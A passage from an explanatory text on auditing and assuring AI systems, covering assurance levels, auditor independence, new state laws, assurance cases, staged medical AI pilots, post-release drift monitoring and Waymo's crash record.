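Developers object that deep access could expose valuable secrets. Casper and colleagues reply that an evaluator can run white-box tools through a controlled interface without downloading the weights, and can read sensitive documents on the company's premises. This answers most of the objection but leaves the company in control of the equipment. More access doesn't guarantee a better audit, since an auditor with all the weights but only three weeks may learn less than one with three months and a good set of test letters.

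### Four AI Assurance Levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scale of AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how far readers can rely on an audit of a company that builds the most advanced models. Each level includes the access given at the level below.

| Level | Time and access | What could still escape the auditor | Rough cost | Feasible, as estimated in January 2026 |
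|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months. Queries to several versions of one system, with safeguards on and off, plus some internal information | Any deliberate concealment, and gaps between documents and practice | $300,000 to $600,000 | Now |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months. Some model internals, samples of training logs, safety documents, interviews | Sophisticated fraud, and problems in areas not sampled | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
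| AAL-3, high | Several years. All models, and authority to examine any process or decision | Compromised monitoring equipment, or collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous. Several audit teams, surprise inspections, tests of the hardware itself | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027 |

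When the proposal appeared, only some recent assessments had reached AAL-1, and none had gone higher. At that level, auditors mostly trust what the company tells them. A typical conclusion would be that in three weeks of testing they found no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. An AAL-2 auditor would rerun a sample of the company's own tests and check that the audited model is the one customers use. AAL-4 is meant for situations such as a treaty between the United States and China, where each side assumes the other will cheat.

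Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They want auditors to examine the whole company, because an accurate audit of a public chatbot can miss an internal version with fewer safeguards and wider permissions. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors do.

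The levels are a useful vocabulary, mainly because their descriptions include what each audit can't detect. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that their cost figures are loose guesses, and they assumed that large investments would start soon when they set dates for the two highest levels. Many of the contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI, so they stand to gain if companies accept the advice.

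### Proving which test ran on which model

Even an honest auditor may not be able to show outsiders that a published score came from the stated model. The supplier could publish a checksum of the model's file before the test, which would commit it to that file but wouldn't prove that the file produced the score.

Secure hardware can connect the two. An enclave is a sealed part of a computer that even the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to read. The supplier loads its encrypted model, the council loads its encrypted letters, and the enclave runs the test without revealing either side's data to the other. The chip then signs a statement containing the score and the checksums of the model, letters and test program. Zhu and colleagues (2024) found that this protection slowed most language model queries on Nvidia's H100 chips by less than 7%, with almost no slowdown for the largest models.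 According to Brundage and colleagues, the nonprofit OpenMined has tried such a system with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but only on small models that weren't in commercial use.

The enclave's signature can be trusted only if the chip that produces it is secure. In 2025 an attack called TEE.fail extracted secret signing keys from Intel and AMD processors with equipment costing less than $1,000. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which a developer has if the test runs in its own data centre, so someone other than the developer should host the enclave.

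Cryptographic proofs do not require trust in the chip. In a zero-knowledge proof, the supplier proves that the committed model turned a given input into a given output, without revealing anything else about the model. This takes far more computing. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) reports needing up to 15 minutes to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. At that rate, proofs for 299 letters would take about 75 hours if the sorter labelled each letter in a single pass. Newer methods may well be faster. The proofs also usually replace the model's ordinary arithmetic with whole-number approximations, so they cover a slightly different system from the one in use.

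Neither technique shows that the test was good. A supplier could also run the test 20 times in an enclave and publish only the best signed result, unless someone keeps a log of every run.

### Who pays, who chooses and who may publish

Evaluators have a reason to be lenient when their next contract depends on pleasing the customer. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) measured this effect in an experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, where each plant normally chose and paid its own pollution auditor. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants then polluted less.

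The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the payment and how much from the rechecks. Pollution readings are also easier to recheck than judgements about AI systems. The experiment is still much better evidence than the evidence behind most claims about independence.

The Federation of American Scientists proposes something similar for AI. A federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors, collect fees from the industry and assign an auditor to each audit. The fee scheme would be voluntary, which is a weakness because the companies with most to hide would have the most reason to stay out. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties and to wait before moving between an auditor and a company it audits. From AAL-3 upwards, someone other than the company would have to fund the audit. The Frontier Model Forum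 (2025), which represents leading AI developers, supports outside assessments "where appropriate". It describes developers as engaging assessors at the times and depths most likely to produce useful results, which leaves the most important choices with the developer.

Control over publication matters as much as payment. If a supplier can suppress a report it dislikes, readers will see mostly favourable reports, even if every evaluator is honest. The council's contract could let the evaluator publish whatever it finds after giving the supplier two weeks to correct factual errors.

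### Laws and public programmes

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, signed in July 2026, is the first American law to require such audits. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue whose models took more than 10^26 calculations to train. Each year from January 2028, they must hire an independent auditor. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor gets all the materials reasonably necessary for the work, but the developer may forbid copying and require the auditor to read them on site.

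The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted report, but no state body has an explicit right to see the full version (DLA Piper, 2026). The developer still chooses and pays the auditor. The audit covers compliance with the Act, which mostly means publishing a safety framework and following it, so a developer that wrote an undemanding framework could pass. Latham & Watkins expects a shortage of auditors, because accountants often lack expertise in AI safety and safety researchers often lack experience of formal audits (*Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

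California has chosen a voluntary scheme. A law that takes effect in January sets requirements for the expertise, methods and independence of verification organisations (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*). A second law creates a state register of AI auditors (CIO Dive). The governor also asked a group of experts whether evaluators should work permanently inside the leading companies (Johnson, 2026, *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*). At national level, AI companies agreed to independent audits in a voluntary accord with the White House in September (The Straits Times, 2026, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*).

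Britain has concentrated on building the profession. The UK government valued its AI assurance industry at £1.01 billion in 2024 and thought it could reach £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to the use of AI came down. Firms that assess other companies' systems make up a fairly small part of it. Besides the consortium that began work in June 2026, the 2025 roadmap promised an £11 million fund for new assurance methods. Britain has since changed prime minister, and the government's website now labels the roadmap as the previous administration's work. That makes the roadmap weaker evidence of what ministers intend to do, though it doesn't cancel the plans. The National Physical Laboratory, the country's measurement institute, has a Centre for AI Measurement, which would be a suitable place to develop test methods that assessors could share.

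### Can an audit do harm?

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American digital rights group, supports outside assessment but warns that a bad system could "do more to protect AI companies than people". CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (September 2026) gives the example of a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of hiring software but seems to have been too narrow to change much. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) checked 391 employers and found that 18 had published an audit. The others may have broken the law, used no such software, or decided that their software fell outside the law's definition, and the public can't tell which.

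Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, makes a related complaint about the White House accord, which doesn't define who counts as an auditor or what independence requires. A firm could assess safeguards it helped to design, or agree to a scope that leaves out the main risks, and customers might read the favourable report as approval of the whole system. Desai's firm sells accredited AI assessments and would benefit from stricter rules, but the problem is real, and similar failures happen even in accounting, which has long-established rules. EY approved the accounts of the German payments company Wirecard for about a decade before €1.9 billion turned out to be missing in 2020.

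One reply is that without audits people would have to rely on the companies' own word, which is worse. Another is that better rules can fix much of this. Auditors can state their scope and assurance level at the top of the report, and Brundage and colleagues want a body that inspects auditors and can withdraw their accreditation. An assessment against a defined standard is also much harder to ignore than a vague review, and CDT (2025) adds that it can lead to specific action, such as a required repair or a ban on sale.

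Suppose that one sorter in ten has a serious fault, and that auditors never fail a sound one. If an auditor who finds 90% of serious faults gives a sorter a clean report, the chance that it has one falls from 10% to about 1%. If the auditor finds only 30% of them, the chance falls to about 7%. The weaker audit still gives the council some information, but it does harm if the council treats it as the stronger one and cancels its own trial, or if the supplier's customers stop asking questions. Before relying on a clean report, the council could ask the auditor for evidence of its detection rate, for instance from a blind exercise in which somebody plants known faults in a sorter and counts how many the auditor finds.

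## Combining the evidence and keeping it valid after release

The council now has results for all four claims about the letter sorter and must decide whether to use it. Some results are strong, one is inconclusive, and all depend on assumptions that may stop being true after release. Somebody has to write down how the results support a decision and keep checking whether they still do.

### An assurance case for the letter sorter

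An assurance case is a structured argument that links a top claim to sub-claims and the evidence for each. The council's top claim might be that the sorter can sort post without a clerk reading every letter first, supported by sub-claims (a) to (d). The case also lists the assumptions behind each piece of evidence and any unresolved doubts. Engineers often draw large cases as trees in Goal Structuring Notation, which has a standard shape for each kind of element, but a table is enough here.

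Suppose that the model's owner released a new snapshot halfway through the council's trial, and that the council repeated only some of its tests.

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption | Recorded doubt | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Misses under 1% of urgent letters | Of 1,941 urgent letters, the sorter missed 7 with the old snapshot and 8 with the new one (the plan allowed 12). It labelled 8% of routine letters urgent | Future post will resemble the trial's | Staff may have overlooked some misses | Supported |
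| (b) Typing errors and rewording cost at most 2 points | On 1,000 letters, accuracy fell by 3 points (95% interval 1.5 to 4.5) | The alterations resemble real ones | Too few altered letters were urgent to test (a) on them | Undecided |
| (c) Reruns agree on at least 99% of labels | 22 of 5,000 labels differed between two runs | The server was as busy as on a normal day | Nobody has tested the new snapshot | Supported for the old snapshot only |
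| (d) A reviewer can trace every decision | The reviewer traced all 299 letters chosen | The post room's register is complete | Up to 1% of decisions could still be untraceable | Supported |

For claim (a), the 95% upper bound on the miss rate is 0.68% with the old snapshot and 0.74% with the new one. If staff overlooked one miss in five, the bounds would rise to 0.85% and 0.93%, which would not change the claim's status. For claim (c), the upper bound on disagreement is 0.63%.

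The case also needs an argument that the four sub-claims are enough to support the top claim. None of them covers the risk that the claims company finds a phrase that gets its letters marked urgent. The council might accept that risk, since the immediate harm is extra checking, but the case should record the risk and who accepted it.

The council could reasonably release the sorter with limits. It would use the old snapshot until somebody repeats the test for claim (c) on the new one, which takes computer time but no new labelling. The sorter would handle email, while clerks keep reading the paper letters, where typing errors did the most damage. Reading those letters takes clerks about 133 hours a month, compared with 667 for reading everything. Meanwhile, the council would pay for the larger test of claim (b), on about 4,600 letters.

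Restricting the sorter to email changes the conditions of claim (a), so the council has to recount the misses for email alone. If three of the seven misses were among 1,550 urgent emails, the upper bound is 0.5%. If all seven were, the upper bound is about 0.85%, which still passes but leaves less room for overlooked misses.

### AMLAS, a method for trained models

Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, set out a way to build such a case while developing a model. They work at the University of York, and their method combines templates for the argument with a process that produces the evidence. For the mole program, its six stages would go roughly as follows:

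1. Scope. The team describes the clinic, the tablet and the dermatologist's role, and decides which safety requirements the model has to meet.
2. Requirements. It turns "patients with melanoma should see a specialist" into measurable requirements, such as flagging 95% of melanomas, including those in dim light.
3. Data. It specifies what the photographs must cover, for example all skin tones, and sets some aside for a final test that the developers can't see.
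4. Training. It justifies the choice of model, trains it and tests it internally.
5. Verification. People independent of the developers test the model on the photographs set aside.
6. Deployment. The team installs the model on the tablet, tests the whole system there, and plans how to detect errors in use.

At each stage the team fills in a template for that part of the argument. According to *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023), the assurance work runs in parallel with development, so a failure at stage five can send the team back to collect more photographs. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies the whole method, which yields 34 items of evidence, to a system that brakes for pedestrians. The safety case is public, but it covers a demonstration system in a simulator under narrow conditions. It shows that a team can finish the process, but a buyer can't tell from it whether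 products with such a case are safer.

AMLAS suits the mole program better than the letter sorter. It covers models that learn from labelled examples before release. The sorter's supplier rents a language model and has never seen its training data, so the supplier could document very little for stages three and four. The safety requirements in AMLAS always concern performance and robustness, so the council would also have to add claims (c) and (d) itself.

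### The Nimrod objection

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a recent safety case. Haddon-Cave (2009), who led the official inquiry, found in *The Nimrod Review* that the people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" after 30 years of flying, and had treated the work as a paperwork exercise. They left many of the listed hazards unresolved and missed the design flaw that led to the fire.

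Leveson (2011) argues in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* that the safety case format encourages bias, because people asked to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and tend to discount the rest. Leveson would have engineers look for ways the system could cause harm, and notes that there is little evidence that safety cases work.

Haddon-Cave was milder and recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter, renaming them "risk cases" and involving the people who operate the equipment. Another reply is to change how the argument works. *Eliminative Argumentation* (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, 2015) proposes listing the reasons a claim might be false and basing confidence on how many of them the evidence rules out. The column of doubts in the council's table is a crude version of this. It will be of little use if the supplier fills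 it in, so the council should choose someone who gains nothing from the release.

Leveson seems right about the incentives. The argument against the assurance-case format is weaker, because people writing a folder of unconnected test reports would have the same motives, and the gaps would be harder to see. But that reply rests on plausibility too. Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill (2017), in *Understanding What It Means for Assurance Cases to "Work"*, surveyed more than 50 publications and interviewed nearly a dozen practitioners about the claimed benefits, but such material is largely experience and opinion. A direct test would be to plant faults in a set of evidence, give it to some reviewers as an assurance case and to others as ordinary reports, and count the faults each group finds. Such experiments are rare, so nobody can say with much confidence that assurance cases help reviewers find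 faults.

### An outside process with early tests

The same shortage of evidence affects newer methods. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, designed a process for outside assessors that examines both how an organisation built a system and how well the system turned out. It has four parts:

- a responsibility matrix, which shows who should do what at each stage, from the original idea to monitoring;
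- interview questions for each role, including leaders, developers, users and the people affected;
- a maturity matrix, which grades each topic from "lagging" to "industry-leading", once for the process and once for the outcome;
- a report template with an overall grade, the lowest of which means that the assessors didn't get enough access to judge.

The team tried it on two systems. One tagged business documents at a private firm, where they interviewed four employees, and the other helped a public agency allocate housing assistance, where they interviewed seven people. They found problems with both. The firm had built its tool partly because managers wanted to be seen doing something with AI, and one of the tool's designers described "building something that no one was asking for". A user of the housing tool wanted to know how it affected people later in the process but had no way to find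 out.

The team then gave six experts a ten-minute presentation and asked for their opinions. Most thought the process was sound and usable, but one couldn't imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to it.

This is thin evidence, as Kim and colleagues mostly acknowledge. The firm had already abandoned the tagging tool, so everyone knew it had failed before the assessors arrived. The team collected no data on model performance in either case, which leaves the outcome half of the matrix almost untested. The people who designed the process also applied it, and nobody compared it with an ordinary review, so the same problems might have come out in any frank conversation with staff. The experts came through the team's own contacts and judged a presentation. Part of the funding came from PwC, which sells assurance services. The trial does show that outsiders can carry out the interviews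 and learn from them. It would take years of comparison to find out whether the process improves systems, and the team proposes such a study.

### Releasing in stages

A trial before release can't include everything that will happen afterwards, so some regulators let a system start under close supervision and loosen it as evidence accumulates. In October 2026 Utah began letting an AI from the company Nolla Health write first prescriptions for acne. The pilot lasts a year and covers only treatments applied to the skin, as Sunil (2026) reports in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes three stages of review by physicians. If the physicians find no errors, the zero-failure bound gives these limits:

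| Stage | What the physician does | Upper bound on the error rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Approves every prescription before the patient gets it | 3.0% |
| Up to the 500th patient | Reviews every decision afterwards | 0.75% from these 400, or 0.6% from all 500 |
| After that | Checks a weekly sample | With 20 a week, 14% after one week and 1.1% after 13 |

The physician stops errors before they reach patients when least is known about the system, but this protection ends early. Even if the first stage has no errors, the error rate could still be 3%, which would mean about 12 wrong prescriptions among the next 400 patients. This is probably tolerable for acne creams, but the same schedule would be reckless for a blood thinner.

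Even 500 clean decisions provide little evidence about a harm that affects one patient in a thousand. Combining the stages is valid only if the company keeps the system unchanged throughout. The physicians may also miss errors, especially if they are bored after approving 80 good prescriptions in a row.

Utah has written pass marks into another pilot, in which a company called Legion renews existing prescriptions. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, physicians must agree with more than 98% of the first 250 decisions, which they review beforehand, and more than 99% of the next 1,000, which they review afterwards. Legion then moves to monthly samples. Because the pass marks apply to observed rates, a system could pass even if its true disagreement rate were above the limit. Four disagreements in 250 would pass but are compatible with a true disagreement rate of 3.6%, and nine in 1,000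 would pass but are compatible with a rate of 1.6%. A third Utah pilot, described in Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, requires review of the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. This is sensible because a good record with allergy pills is weak evidence of how well a system will handle antidepressants.

### Noticing when the evidence expires

After release, either the sorter or the post can change, and each needs its own check. The owner of a rented model may change it without notice, so the council can run the same few hundred letters through the sorter every month and compare the labels with last month's. Repeating the same letters won't reveal a change in the post, such as a new benefit form that produces a kind of urgent letter nobody had seen in the spring, so the council also has to look at new letters.

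Checking a random sample of the letters labeled routine is a poor way to find urgent ones among them, which is the error that matters most. The sorter labels about 17,000 letters a month as routine. If it misses 1% of urgent letters, ten of those 17,000 are urgent, and a sample of 400 has only a 21% chance of including at least one. If it missed 5%, the chance would still be only 69%.

But a clerk eventually reads every routine letter to answer it. If clerks press a button whenever they find one that should have been urgent, the council gets a nearly complete count of missed urgent letters, though a couple of weeks late. At the miss rate in the trial, it should expect about four reports a month. An alarm set at ten reports a month would go off by chance about once in 20 years. If the miss rate rose to 1%, the alarm would go off in the first month a little over half the time. This depends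 on busy clerks remembering to press the button, so the council should also look into any month with no reports.

Some signs of drift (a gradual change in the inputs or in the right answers) appear sooner. The council can track the share of letters in each language, their average length and the share labelled urgent. A jump in any of these is a good reason to label a fresh batch of letters and check whether the sorter is making more mistakes. The law can also change what counts as urgent while the letters look the same, and only a person who knows the law will notice.

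A change to the sorter itself should trigger retesting, but not necessarily of everything:

| Change | Results that lapse | Results that stand |
|---|---|---|
| New model snapshot | (a), (b) and (c) | (d), after checking that the log records the new version |
| New instructions or examples | (a), (b) and (c) | (d), after the same check |
| New scanning software | (a), (b) and (c) for paper letters, and (d) for the stored text | Everything for email |
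| New type of chip or server | (c), with a quick check of (a) | (d) |
| New logging software | (d) | (a), (b) and (c) |
| New kind of letter | (a) and (b) for those letters | (d), and probably (c) |

Retesting takes much less work than the first trial because the council has already labelled the letters. Running a new set of instructions on the 1,941 urgent letters takes an afternoon. The council should still withhold the letters from the supplier and replace some of them each year.

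### Approving changes in advance

Frequent retesting is awkward in medicine, where a significant change to a device normally needs a new application to the regulator. A developer that finds a way to catch more melanomas might leave the old version in clinics for months. A 2022 US law lets manufacturers get future changes approved together with the device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explained how in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan for Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2024).

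A plan has three parts. For the mole program, they might contain the following:

- Description of modifications: the company will retrain the model on photographs from new tablet cameras.
- Modification protocol: it will test each new version on at least 400 new melanomas, and release the version only if it meets a pass mark written into the plan. The protocol also covers how the company will collect data, retrain, and tell users about the update.
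- Impact assessment: the new photographs might make the program worse on older tablets or on darker skin, so the company will test those separately.

The company can release a new version without another application as long as it follows the plan and the version passes the test. A change outside the plan, such as using the program on children, may need a new application.

The plan fixes the pass mark in advance, but quality can still decline. If each version may be up to one point worse than the previous one, ten updates could lower the score by ten points without breaking a rule. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2021) studied this problem, which they call bio-creep, in *Approval Policies for Modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. The simplest defence is to compare every version with the original as well as with its predecessor. Such a plan also depends on the manufacturer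 controlling its own model, so a company that rents one would have to stay on a fixed snapshot between planned updates.

### What Waymo's record shows

Waymo's driverless taxis have one of the largest field records of any AI system. Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, reports the company's figure of 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles to June 2026. Waymo (2026) estimates that this prevented 841 injury crashes. These figures imply about 185 injury crashes where human drivers would have had more than 1,000, a difference too large to be due to chance.

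The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, reached a similar conclusion using data from an earlier period. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read incident reports from 2021 to 2024 and judged which incidents a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They counted 64 for Waymo's driverless cars in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% interval from 60% to 75%. The judgements were subjective, but studies using other methods have found similar results.

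Even so, on 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways. Three of the cars had driven into a closed construction area on Route 101, and another had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. The state's motor vehicle department called the freeway service an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo says that there were no injuries or collisions, and it has since paused driverless freeway rides in every city.

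The record is compatible with the ban because it doesn't cover freeways. Waymo compares its cars with human drivers on surface streets, and Teoh and colleagues left out freeways because the driverless cars didn't yet use them. Passengers have been able to take freeway trips in California only since November 2025. Crash counts also leave out cases where a car drives into a work zone while the workers are elsewhere. A monitoring plan based only on injuries would have missed the problem until somebody was hurt.

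Averages also hide variation between the places that have data. The crash rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and in Austin it was 4% higher, on a small sample, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Teoh and colleagues had data on only three crashes with cyclists. The interval runs from 62% below the human rate to almost four times that rate, so their study supports no conclusion about cyclists.

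Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT, raised a further difficulty with Sataua: Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so many of the miles belong to versions no longer on the road. By the strict rule in the council's table, most of that evidence has lapsed. That would be too harsh here, because results have stayed good through years of updates. This is some evidence about how Waymo tests its updates, but it doesn't show that the latest version is as good as the average, and outsiders couldn't easily tell if it got worse. IIHS considers the federal reporting system inadequate for continuous monitoring, partly because companies have to report crashes but not miles, which only Waymo publishes.

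The construction zones also show why a claim to have fixed a fault needs its own evidence. KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* reports that similar incidents in May had already led to restrictions and corrective action. Waymo brought freeway rides back gradually from late July, and by November its cars were entering closures again. The department will keep the ban until Waymo demonstrates that its correction works, which more miles on city streets won't do. Waymo could instead test the cars, with a specialist behind the wheel, at closures with different layouts of cones, signs and lorries. If they stayed out of 299 varied closures in a row, Waymo could say with 95% confidence that the rate of entry was below 1%. The fleet might pass hundreds of closures a week, so the state could reasonably ask for far more tests.
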